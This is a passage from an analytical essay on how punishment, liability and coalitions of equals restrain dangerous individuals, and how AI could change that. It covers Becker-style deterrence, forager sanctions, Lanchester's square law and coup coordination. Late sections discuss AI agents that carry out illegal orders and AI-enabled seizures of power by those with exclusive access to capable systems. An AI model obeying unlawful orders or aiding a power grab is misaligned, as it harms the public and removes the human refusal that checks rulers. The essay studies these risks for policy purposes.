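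Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that most researchers study one property of punishment at a time, usually certainty, although every punishment has some certainty, severity and speed. Becker's inequality supports their objection, because the effect of severity depends on certainty. Adding 100 to the loss adds 50 to the expected loss when the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, but only 1 when the chance is 1 per cent. Mears and Stafford think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters. That seems too pessimistic about arrest but about right for long sentences. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary from the US Justice Department's research institute, quotes the National Academy of Sciences' finding that studies can't show whether capital punishment increases homicide, reduces it or does neither.

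The *p* in the model is also the offender's own estimate, which may be wrong. In 1967, Britain made it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably, but soon began to rise again. Roodman reports one possible explanation, that the publicity made drivers overestimate the risk of being tested until they learned from experience that it was lower. In 1970, the police gave only one breath test for every 2 million miles driven.

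These studies measure how thieves, robbers, drunk drivers and ordinary murderers respond to small changes in risk. They are good evidence that the threat of arrest restrains many people. But none of them observed anybody who wanted to kill thousands of people, so they are weak evidence about the few who matter most here.

### Penalties run out

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar Steven Shavell described how liability deters less when whoever causes the harm can't pay for all of it. A firm worth $1 million has no more reason to prevent a $100 million accident than a $1 million one, because a court can't take more than the firm has. Prison and execution let the state take a person's liberty and life as well as money, but even losing all three can't match the harm of killing five thousand people.

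A penalty can deter someone even if it is smaller than the harm he would cause, as long as it outweighs what he would gain from the crime. A robber who might kill a witness has fairly little to gain from it. Deterrence is harder when someone values the deaths themselves. Suppose each death is worth 1 to him, and everything he has, including his life, is worth 1,000. If he is 90 per cent certain of punishment, he can expect to lose at most 900. The threat deters him from killing 100 people but not from killing 5,000. Bigger attacks by such a person are harder to deter because the benefit to him grows with each death, while the penalty can't exceed everything he has.

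Stigler identified a related problem, which he called marginal deterrence. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, someone who has committed an assault loses nothing more by killing his victim. If a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the crime, but for murder they soon reach the maximum. Anders Breivik killed 77 people and received 21 years of preventive detention, which courts can extend. He could have received the same sentence, Norway's maximum at the time, for one murder, so there was little additional penalty to deter him from killing more people.

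In *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (2001), Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody found 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run in states that passed such laws. They suggested that some criminals facing life in prison were killing victims and witnesses to avoid arrest. Most of those states passed their laws within a few years of each other, so something else that changed in the mid-1990s might explain the result. I would be surprised if the effect were that large, but Stigler's argument does predict an increase.

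Stigler also noted that the state pursues people more tenaciously for larger crimes, so a higher *p* partly makes up for the limit on *L*. Anyone who killed five thousand people would face one of the largest manhunts in history, and an attacker who hopes to go home afterwards has to take that into account. But even a large manhunt can take years, as when the FBI took nearly seven to conclude that Bruce Ivins had sent the anthrax letters.

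### Attackers who expect to die

The threat of punishment does not deter someone who plans to die before he can be caught. The FBI's *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents* (2014) covers 160 American attacks between 2000 and 2013. The attacker killed himself in 64 of them (40 per cent) and police killed him in another 25, so he died in about 56 per cent of the attacks.

More attackers intend to die than actually do. Jillian Peterson and James Densley built a database of 172 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They classed 69 per cent as suicidal, 30 per cent before the attack and another 39 per cent during it. Among the deadliest lone attackers, those responsible for the Las Vegas shooting, the Nice truck attack and the Germanwings crash all died, while the man who set fire to the Daegu underground train had wanted to die but survived, and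 Breivik surrendered.

A threat to what such people leave behind can sometimes deter them. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied Israel's demolition of Palestinian homes in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015). When the army destroyed the homes of suicide attackers and their accomplices, suicide attacks fell at once, though the effect faded. When it destroyed houses because of their location, attacks increased. The first finding suggests that some people who are ready to die still care what happens to their families, though the threat would not deter someone who hates his family. The policy also punishes relatives for something they didn't do, and international law forbids collective punishment.

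Suicidal attackers can also fear failure. Guards and barriers may deter someone who wants to die while killing a crowd, even though prison doesn't, because he might die before reaching his victims. But he may choose another target instead.

### What deterrence can explain

The figure of 69 per cent is consistent with punishment deterring most potential mass killers, because it covers only people who were not deterred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would carry out a massacre if nobody punished them, and that 70 of them want to die. If fear of punishment stops 900 of the other 930, it prevents nine attacks in ten, yet 70 of the 100 remaining attackers are suicidal.

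Deterrence may therefore explain why many people who want to go on living don't commit massacres, but it can't explain why suicidal attackers didn't kill more people. Nearly 120 of the 172 shooters in Peterson and Densley's database were suicidal, so the threat of prison had little effect on them, yet none of the 172 killed more than 60 people. Perhaps they didn't want to kill thousands, didn't know how, or lacked the patience to find out. The database may also omit more ambitious attackers because they were caught before they could act.

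In the model of expected acts, if ability became common, enforcement could keep catastrophes rare only by deterring or stopping all but about one in 10,000 of the people with both motive and ability. If even one in ten of them is willing to die, threats alone won't deter that tenth, and police would have to intercept nearly all of those people.

Deterrence probably works better on the people around an attacker than on the attacker himself. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argue in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that terrorist groups depend on financiers, leaders and other supporters who have property, families and political goals, and that states can threaten these even if they cannot deter the bomber. A chemist who is unwilling to die for the cause may refuse to help because he fears prison. If an AI agent does the chemist's work, the plot no longer depends on a person whom the threat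 of prison could deter.

### Cybercrime, where capture is unlikely

Online crime gives some idea of what happens when offenders are hard to identify and often out of reach. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. The think tank Third Way estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that only about 3 in 1,000 reported incidents led to an arrest, or perhaps 1 in 2,000 of all incidents, including unreported ones. By comparison, American police at the time cleared about 46 per cent of reported violent crimes.

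If the chance of arrest is 1 in 2,000, deterring a crime worth $10,000 would take a penalty as bad for the offender as losing more than $20 million. But that estimate of the odds is old and rough, and it applies to each incident, while one person may commit many. Someone who commits 1,000 such crimes has about a 39 per cent chance of being arrested at least once, if the risks are independent. One arrest can also account for many victims. In the summer of 2025, an Interpol operation across Africa led to 1,209 arrests over crimes with nearly 88,000 victims, or about one arrest for every 73 victims.

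Prosecutors can't always punish an offender they have identified. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with running LockBit, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded ransoms. They said it had attacked more than 2,500 victims and collected at least $500 million. The US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. Rostislav Panev, whom prosecutors accused of writing software for LockBit, was in Israel, which extradited him to the United States in March 2025.

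Police can still make such crime harder or less attractive. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimated that ransom payments fell by about 35 per cent in 2024, and partly credited police operations against gangs such as LockBit. Cheaper measures can work on beginners. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people that it was illegal to hire services that knock websites offline. Ben Collier and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that attacks on British targets stopped growing in those months, while attacks on American targets kept rising.

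Cybercrime differs from mass killing in more than the risk of arrest. Most cybercriminals want money, a far more common motive than wanting strangers dead. They can work from another continent, try again after a failure, and count on many victims to keep quiet. When the gang DarkSide shut down a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, it announced that it was after money and didn't want to cause trouble for society. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that crime becomes common where many people have a motive and few expect punishment. Hackers have had something close to impunity for decades without killing thousands of people, which suggests that a lack of motive, or the difficulty of killing through a computer, has held them back.

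### What AI does to the chance of capture

AI can help an offender hide. A language model could have rewritten Kaczynski's manifesto in a different style, though his brother might still have recognised the ideas. A criminal can also use a model to write messages in a language he doesn't speak or to maintain several false identities.

AI also helps investigators. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match anonymous accounts to their owners' other profiles by comparing what they had written. In their best results, the models found 68 per cent of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. The technique works on people who write a lot in public, which includes many angry young men but not careful professionals. The same tool would help a government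 find its critics, which is one of the problems with mass surveillance as a remedy.

Chatbots also create a new kind of evidence, because a person who asks a company's model for help, instead of running an open-weight model at home, leaves a record that the police may later obtain. But the record deters only people who know about it and believe somebody will act on it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI only banned the attacker's account. If users learn that a ban is the usual consequence, the threat may fade, as it did for British drivers.

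Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger. The answer matters little for deterring suicidal attackers, who don't mind being identified afterwards, but it matters a great deal for intercepting them, because the police can stop such an attacker only if they notice him in time.

### Punishing someone for what an agent did

An AI agent has no liberty or savings for a court to take away, and its developer can run another copy if somebody shuts one down. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents might carry out illegal orders more readily than human subordinates would, and they propose designing agents that refuse to break the law. Otherwise the law has to reach the user who gave the instructions, the deployer who offered the agent as a service, or the developer who trained the model.

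A user who deliberately sets an agent to kill is the easy case legally, because criminal law already treats people as killers if they kill with a tool or through someone who doesn't know what he is doing. The practical difficulty is that an investigator who traces an attack to an agent still has to find out who was directing it.

Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), propose systems that tie an agent's actions to a user or another responsible party. Tobin South and colleagues develop one such system in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend the standards websites already use for logins, so that an agent carries credentials showing which agent it is, whom it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. A bank or laboratory supplier could then turn away any agent without these credentials.

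Such credentials would work much like number plates. They would make honest users accountable and unmarked agents conspicuous, but a criminal could steal someone else's. They also would not stop an agent that never has to deal with anyone who checks them.

Developers and deployers are much easier to deter than a lone attacker, because they are easy to find, have money to lose and want to stay in business. Courts and legislators have begun to reject the defence that the AI acted on its own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue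 that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and a developer would probably argue both if a murderer misused its model.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for AI. But a separate directive, which makes producers liable for defective software as well as defective goods, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured people claim compensation if they can show that the product was defective. It is unclear whether a model that followed a murderer's instructions exactly would count as defective.

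Shavell's problem also applies to AI developers, but with larger sums. Chalfin and McCrary value a life lost to murder at about $7 million, so an attack that killed five thousand people would cost $35 billion. A few AI companies could pay that, but a start-up or a university group that published an open-weight model could not, and so would have less reason to take care. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award extra damages for smaller, survivable accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still have the money. This works only if such an accident happens before a catastrophe does, and only on developers whom a court can reach.

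## How groups of equals restrain a dangerous individual

People without police or courts have also had to deal with dangerous neighbours. Their main advantage is the rough equality that Hobbes noticed. The weakest person can kill the strongest, either by stealth, such as while he sleeps, or with the help of allies.

Hobbes argued that equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has a reason to attack first. But the same equality also allows egalitarian enforcement, in which people who fear a dangerous individual, and are each about as strong as he is, join together to control him without a sovereign.

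### The reverse dominance hierarchy

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that small egalitarian societies have a "reverse dominance hierarchy," in which the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. He thought people maintained equality on purpose, whereas earlier anthropologists had mostly attributed it to circumstances, such as nomads being unable to own more than they can carry. In his view, humans are as inclined to dominate and submit as other apes are, but they also resent being dominated and can talk to each other about what to do.

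Boehm searched perhaps half of the relevant ethnography in English and French for reports of ordinary group members punishing people who tried to control them. He found only a few dozen usable reports in scores of books on foragers (people who live by hunting and gathering). He expanded this survey in the book *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). The table lists the sanctions from mildest to most severe, with the foraging peoples he names for each.

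| Sanction | Example | Peoples named |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | The Pintupi of Australia criticised a leader who made decisions on his own | Pintupi, !Kung, Mbuti, another Kalahari people |
| Ridicule | A Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, and they showed him that they found it funny | Hadza, !Kung, Mbuti, Paliyan, Ngukurr |
| Disobedience | The Arapaho of North America let a chief keep his title but ignored his orders | Arapaho, Utku, Birhor, Sirionó |
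| Ostracism | The Aranda of Australia sent a man away for several weeks for usurping other people's ritual rights | Aranda, Mbuti, Utku, G/wi |
| Deposing or deserting a leader | Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his plans became almost suicidal | Apache, Assiniboin, Coeur d'Alene, Batek, Andaman Islanders, Southern Ute |
| Execution | The Iliaura of Australia handed a quarrelsome man over to another group that was seeking revenge | Iliaura, !Kung, Comanche, several Inuit groups, Aboriginal people in Arnhem Land |

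Execution was not necessarily as common as ridicule, even though each row has roughly the same number of peoples. An anthropologist who visits for a year can easily miss a cool greeting or a pointed joke, whereas people talk about an execution for generations, and Boehm thinks many of his reports of executions come from such stories. Colonial governments also suppressed executions, or at least discouraged people from admitting to them. Boehm considers the reports too few for statistics. They show which sanctions people used on several continents, but not how often.

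Mild sanctions can work on frightening people. Inuttiaq, the religious leader of a band of fewer than thirty Utku Inuit in northern Canada, was an intense man who never lost his temper, and his neighbours thought he might kill if he ever did. When he began telling people to stand up at certain points in church services, they obeyed at first. Then more and more of them ignored him, until he gave up. Standing up was a small burden, but Boehm thinks they worried about what he might order next.

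Some people don't respond to ridicule or disobedience, and others are so dangerous that nobody dares to try either. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded how one !Kung community in the Kalahari killed /Twi, a man who had killed more than once. They ambushed him in daylight and wounded him, but he fought back, and other people were hurt or killed. As he lay dying, the men shot poisoned arrows into him until, one witness said, he looked like a porcupine. After his death, the women joined the men in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

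Sharing the responsibility also protects the killers. An execution can start a feud if the man's family wants revenge, so communities often asked one of his relatives to kill him. A Hadza hunter, with weapons made for large game, can also kill a man he fears while that man sleeps, an example of what Hobbes called "secret machination."

Boehm found no nomadic band in which a bully ruled for life and passed his power to an heir. The closest case was a powerful shaman in Greenland who killed repeatedly while his neighbours treated him with great "respect". He was still alive when the observers left. Boehm guesses that somebody eventually stopped him, but there is no evidence of it.

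### Why numbers win

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a mathematical model of combat during the First World War that helps explain why a group can afford to do this. Suppose two sides have strengths *A* and *B*. Each unit of the first side destroys the second at a rate *α*, and each unit of the second destroys the first at a rate *β*:

*dB/dt = −αA and dA/dt = −βB*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *αA² − βB²* stays constant throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when *αA² = βB²*, which is Lanchester's square law. If one fighter (*A* = 1) faces *n* opponents (*B* = *n*), he needs *α/β = n²* to match them. Against ten people who can all attack at once, he must be 100 times as effective as each of them.

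A larger group does more damage and also spreads the enemy's attacks over more people. If ten people have to fight a dangerous individual one at a time, for instance through a narrow doorway, they lose the second advantage. Each duel then takes the same share of his strength, so under Lanchester's linear law he needs to be only ten times as effective as each of them, or *n* times for a group of *n*.

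The square law also makes attacking in a group much safer for each member. The next table gives the expected deaths among the attackers if the dangerous man is four times as effective as any of his neighbours and the fight continues until one side is dead.

| Attackers | Expected deaths among them | Risk to each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2% |

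Two attackers would both die killing him, while ten attacking together would hardly be in danger. If the ten attacked one at a time, he would kill four of them on average. /Twi's neighbours seem to have been unluckier or less well organised than the ten in the table.

The model makes the strong assumptions that everyone fights to the end, all members of the group are equally good fighters, everyone can reach the target, and nobody is taken by surprise. It also assumes that a wounded man loses fighting power in proportion to his wounds. If a lone fighter instead keeps his full strength until he drops, he needs to be only *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times as effective as each opponent, which is 55 times for ten opponents. The square law has had mixed support in studies of real battles, because soldiers hide, run away and get in each other's way. Still, hardly anyone is even ten times as dangerous as a healthy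 adult with the same weapon, so these corrections rarely change who wins.

Groups of strangers sometimes use this advantage today. In the FBI's study of 160 active-shooter attacks, unarmed citizens restrained the attacker in 21 of them (13 per cent). But a majority can use its strength only if its members know that they are in danger and from whom. On 11 September 2001, passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by telephone that hijackers had flown other aircraft into buildings, and they attacked the four men who had taken over theirs. The hijackers crashed the plane in a field, killing everyone aboard, but they didn't reach Washington. The passengers on the earlier flights also outnumbered their hijackers, but they had good reason to expect an ordinary hijacking, in which it is usually safest to sit still.

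### Who goes first

The table gives the risks when everyone attacks together, but somebody has to propose the attack. That person may become the dangerous man's next victim if the others stay silent or one of them warns him. Each person would prefer that someone else go first, so the whole group can live in fear of a man it could easily overpower.

Earlier models had trouble explaining how punishment could begin, since the first punishers would bear the full burden themselves. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modelled a solution in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010). Members first signal whether they are willing to punish, which leaves them slightly worse off. Those who are willing act only if enough others signal too, and each loses less as more people join in. A willing punisher in a timid group therefore loses little,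 because he never attacks alone. In this model, punishers can spread through a population even if they start out rare.

Gossip could serve as such a signal. A man who mentions to his cousin that somebody is acting superior risks little, and learns from the reply whether the cousin agrees. Boehm adds in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that groups need to be close to unanimous before they punish anyone. If a bare majority acts and the offender's friends defend him, the fight can do more harm than he did.

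Restraining a dangerous individual can also be less of a burden for some members of a group than for others. Glowacki and von Rueden (2015), in *Leadership solves collective action problems in small-scale societies*, found that leaders among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Nyangatom of Ethiopia tended to be larger, better connected or more knowledgeable than others, all of which can make leading less burdensome. These advantages make them natural candidates to act first against a dangerous individual, but also to become dangerous themselves.

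The biologist Paul Bingham thinks weapons made it possible for groups to restrain a dangerous individual. In *Human Uniqueness* (1999) he argued that once our ancestors could throw accurately enough to kill at a distance, many of them could attack one target at the same time with little risk to themselves. In Lanchester's terms, throwing moved them from the linear law to the square law. Chimpanzees have to bite and hit, so they get in each other's way and are in danger as soon as they come close. Boehm similarly argues that spears and other projectiles made weaker men dangerous to stronger ones. Both accounts fit the mathematics, but spears and throwing sticks rarely survive from the relevant period, so it is hard to test whether weapons came before equality.

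In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), Richard Wrangham proposes that for at least 300,000 years, coalitions of men killed those who were violent and domineering, and that this gradually bred a calmer species. He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Compared with chimpanzees, humans show very little reactive aggression and a lot of proactive aggression. Wrangham likens humans to domesticated animals, which are less reactive than their wild ancestors and tend to have shorter faces. Modern humans also have shorter faces than earlier humans did. But faces may have changed for other reasons, and nobody knows how many men such coalitions killed or how many children those men already had.

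Even if Wrangham is right, his hypothesis offers little reassurance about catastrophic misuse. Executions would have selected against men who lost their tempers, but the executioners needed patience and secrecy. Someone who spends months preparing to kill thousands of people is using proactive aggression, which this selection would not have reduced and may even have favoured.

### How often people really punish

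In well-known laboratory experiments, members of a small group can contribute money to a common fund that benefits everyone, then pay to take money away from those who contributed little. Many pay even when they will never meet the same people again, and contributions rise. Some economists concluded that people will punish unfairness at their own expense, and that this willingness holds societies together.

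Francesco Guala disputes this in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012). He accepts that people behave this way in laboratories, but he found no good evidence that small egalitarian societies rely on individuals who make large sacrifices to punish others. These societies usually use sanctions that require little sacrifice, such as gossip, mockery and moving away, and when they do something more drastic they tend to do it together. His objection weakens the theory of the self-sacrificing punisher more than it weakens Boehm's account, since Boehm's foragers also start with such sanctions and act together when they use more drastic ones.

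In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) analysed 308 conversations that she recorded in 1974 and 1996–97 among the people Lee called the !Kung. Criticism came up in 171 of them (56 per cent) and praise in 22 (7 per cent). When several people criticised someone together, an average of about seven adults took part.

Two of the men in her notes kept acting like big shots. Their neighbours joked about it at first, and when that didn't work, they criticised the men harshly over the following days. People then refused to share meat with one of the men, who left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat with everybody.

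Wiessner's records show that community members watch each other constantly and usually want to correct people who misbehave and keep them in the group. She also found that criticism is risky. A harsh critic can lose friends, a productive hunter may leave and deprive the group of his meat, and an argument can turn violent. When arguments turn deadly, those killed are often bystanders. Her sample wasn't random, and records of conversations don't capture people quietly withdrawing their help from someone.

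Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield found even less punishment by outsiders in *Evidence for Third-Party Mediation but Not Punishment in Mentawai Justice* (2022), a study of 444 offences among the Mentawai, who grow crops on an Indonesian island and have no chiefs. The victims or their families usually demanded payment. Third parties mediated, but Singh and Garfield found no case in which one directly punished the offender. Most of the offences were nothing like serial murder, though, and everyone has a stake in stopping a killer who threatens the whole group. The Mentawai evidence therefore doesn't rule out coalitions against such a killer, but it does suggest that people seldom take risks over a stranger's grievance.

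### How equal these groups are

Boehm's political equality applies mainly to adult men. Within the household, a man could often give orders to his wife and children, and the band considered this a private matter. Anthropologists also disagree about how typical equal societies were. Singh and Luke Glowacki argue that scholars have underestimated how many people lived in settled, stratified communities long before farming. They also say today's foragers may be a bad guide to the past, because farmers have often pushed them onto poor land. David Graeber and David Wengrow doubt that the term "egalitarian society" has a clear meaning.

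Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, looked for more systematic evidence. They first searched a large ethnographic database for passages about rank and status in 73 cultures that live mainly by foraging. In the first 400 passages, hierarchy came up more often than equality, though they warn that their search terms may have caused this. They then analysed 666 observations from four African groups that probably share no recent ancestry. In the three groups that ate most of their food soon after getting it and stored little, people formed coalitions against anyone who behaved as a superior. The fourth group, which invested more in future returns, used fewer such methods.

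The coalitions are real, and people in unrelated groups form them. But Thomson and colleagues chose to study African foragers partly because these are among the most equal peoples known, and the study can't establish how humans lived for most of prehistory. Wrangham's hypothesis needs coalitions to have killed violent men over a very long time and in many places, so these doubts seriously weaken it. They matter less to the question here, which is whether a group of rough equals can control a dangerous member when it wants to.

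### Innocent people and awkward ones

A community without courts can easily punish the wrong person. In one case from the central Canadian Arctic, people believed that an old woman had used sorcery against a man who had rejected her. When he died, they killed her and her sons. Communities in Alaska executed people for witchcraft and adultery as well as for brutality. In *Homicide among the Gebusi of New Guinea*, Knauft reports one of the highest homicide rates ever measured, among a people who often killed those they suspected of sorcery. He sees similarities with violence among the !Kung, the Hadza and other very egalitarian peoples. A society of equals without a state can therefore prevent tyranny and still leave people in considerable danger from each other, as Hobbes expected.

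Groups also punish people who are merely difficult, though more mildly. The Utku kept their distance from a woman named Niqi, who was irritable and shared less food than they thought she should. They did the same to Jean Briggs, the American anthropologist who lived with them and described Inuttiaq. She had argued angrily with visiting sportsmen who had ruined one of the band's two canoes and wanted to borrow the other. Hardly anyone visited her for months, until somebody explained to the Utku that she had been angry on their behalf.

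Briggs's neighbours could correct their mistake because they had only stopped visiting her. They had noticed real signs of anger but misread what the signs meant, and anyone who tries to identify dangerous people by their behaviour can make the same mistake. A group may act too late if it waits until it is certain, but acting early will punish many people like Briggs.

### Why it weakened in larger societies

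Some foragers who settled in permanent villages and stored food, such as the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast of North America, came to accept powerful leaders. Some of the Kwakiutl's neighbours also settled and stored food but kept their leaders weak. But a man who controls a store of food can hire others to fight for him. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, which reprints parts of Boehm's article, includes his remark that a community can readily assassinate its leader if he has no bodyguards or loyal police.

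Bodyguards can protect a chief from a larger group that fails to unite. Suppose a chief has 20 guards and faces four villages of ten men each, all equally good fighters. If the villages join forces, the square law predicts that they will destroy the guards and lose five or six men. If he attacks the villages one after another, his 20 men are an even match for all 40. People in larger societies also have more trouble finding out who agrees with them, because a villager can't gossip with thousands of strangers.

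Chiefdoms and states therefore replaced much of the enforcement by equals with police, who can protect people from one another much better than a band can. The new problem was the ruler, whom ordinary people could no longer simply overpower, although he still needed guards who might turn on him.

The !Kung knew who /Twi was and what he had done, and they executed him after he had killed repeatedly. A lone attacker in a modern city can escape this kind of control by preparing among people who don't know him, and if his first attack kills thousands, stopping him afterwards is too late to save them. Families, colleagues and classmates can still notice something wrong, as Kaczynski's brother did, but they now usually have to tell the police rather than deal with him themselves.

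### If only a few people have the strongest AI

Rough equality depends on facts that AI could change. A single person with exclusive use of very capable systems could be as effective as a large group, and he could close both routes Hobbes described, stealth and coalition. Software that constantly watches for threats would make stealth much harder. Software that reads messages could find a coalition when it was still two people complaining to each other. Attacking opponents at that stage would be like fighting them one at a time. To defeat *n* opponents this way, he would need to be *n* times as effective as each of them, while fighting them all at once would require him to be *n*² times as effective.

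Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar include exclusive access to AI systems among the main dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry especially that the heads of AI companies and governments could plan and carry out a seizure of power using systems that nobody else has. Replacing a ruler's soldiers with machines would increase the danger, since machines could be built without the ability to refuse orders.

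Developers already keep some capabilities from the public, mostly for good reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to offer it to paying users within days. But the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of that month. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Much of this is welcome because it should help keep dangerous abilities away from murderers, but every such restriction also leaves a company's own staff and chosen customers with abilities that everybody else lacks.

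How much this matters depends partly on how long the advantage lasts. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. There was still a gap in September 2026. On an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro and said this was ahead of its open-weight rivals. A gap in points can't be converted precisely into months, and a model can be much further behind on one dangerous skill than on an average of many ordinary skills.

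Suppose an AI system's effectiveness doubled every four months. A three-month lead would make the leader about 1.7 times as effective as the next actor, and a one-year lead would make him eight times as effective. To match ten equals who attack together, he would need to be 100 times as effective, which would take a lead of about 27 months. On those assumptions, present gaps are too small to protect anyone from a determined coalition of other companies and governments. The gaps could grow if the leading developer stopped sharing its best models and used them to build better ones.

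Computing power may create more inequality than secrecy does. Publishing a model's parameters gives people equal access to its abilities but not equal power, because a company can run a million copies while a hobbyist runs one. Under Lanchester's square law of combat, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number, so having ten times as many units is worth as much as having units that are 100 times as good. Combat equations apply only loosely to software, however, and a million copies may simply repeat each other's mistakes.

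### If everyone has it

Broad access keeps any one person from becoming too powerful for the others to control, but it gives them less time to organise. If ten neighbours and the man they fear all become 60 times as deadly, the ratio between them stays the same, and the ten still win if they fight together. But a man who would have needed a whole day to kill them now needs 24 minutes. If they take an hour to find each other and agree on what to do, he can kill them all before they act.

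Some weapons remove the advantage of numbers. Lanchester's square law assumes that a fighter deals with opponents one by one, so a larger group takes more of his effort to defeat. But a larger group gives a contagious pathogen more people to infect. The attacker may also be far away or unidentified. In such cases the group needs protection from the weapon itself, because overpowering the attacker after its release does not stop the harm.

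Equality would then have the effect Hobbes feared. Everyone could kill everyone else, and whoever attacked first would have the advantage. The !Kung could wait until /Twi had shown that he was dangerous, but neighbours who expected the first attack to kill thousands would have to act on suspicion alone, as the people who killed the old woman and her sons did.

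## How rulers depend on people who can refuse

A chief with bodyguards has less to fear from his neighbours, but he has to keep the bodyguards on his side. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan or emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

A modern ruler who wants a massacre also needs people to draw up the lists, drive the trains, guard the prisoners and fire the guns. These people can refuse openly, and a regiment can even change sides. They can also resist quietly. A clerk can lose a file, a colonel can take the wrong road, and an official can warn the victims. If enough of them do such things, the ruler can't carry out his plan.

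### Why refusing is a gamble

A soldier who hates an order still has to guess what the other soldiers will do. If he refuses alone, his officers can arrest him and give the job to someone else. If most of the army refuses, nobody may be left to arrest him, and those who obeyed may end up on trial.

Suppose a soldier who refuses loses *P* if too few others join him. Carrying out the order would distress him by *M*, and having obeyed would cost him *L* if the order collapses before he has to act on it. If *p* is the chance, in his view, that enough others will refuse, he does better to refuse when:

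*p × L + (1 − p) × M > (1 − p) × P*

The left side is his expected loss from obeying and the right side is his expected loss from refusing. As long as the punishment is worse than the distress, this is the same as:

*p > (P − M) / (P − M + L)*

With invented values of 100 for *P* and 20 for both *M* and *L*, the soldier refuses only if he is more than 80 per cent sure the others will refuse too. If the order distresses him twice as much, he still needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. A soldier can therefore find an order much more repugnant than before and still obey it, because his choice depends so much on what he expects the others to do. Only someone who would rather take the punishment than carry out the order will refuse regardless of what the others do.

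The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one such person. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to a mutiny. Suppose the first of 100 soldiers will refuse alone, the second will refuse if one other has, the third if two others have, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. But if the second soldier also waits for two others, only the first refuses, although opinion in the unit has hardly changed.

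### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh applied similar reasoning to coups in *Seizing Power* (2014), using data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Lawfare, he found that 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 per cent of those in Latin America had at least one attempt in that period.

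In Singh's account, as War on the Rocks describes it, coups are games in which officers are uncertain which side to choose. He rejects the idea that they are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, in which officers back the side they prefer. Officers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses the danger of choosing wrongly. Most therefore try to join the side they expect the others to join.

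This explains why plotters hurry to seize broadcasting stations. An officer who hears a broadcast that the coup is winning also knows that every other officer has heard it, which he wouldn't know from a secret message. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes how much of Singh's argument rests on it. If the plotters can make victory look inevitable, even officers who dislike them will go along.

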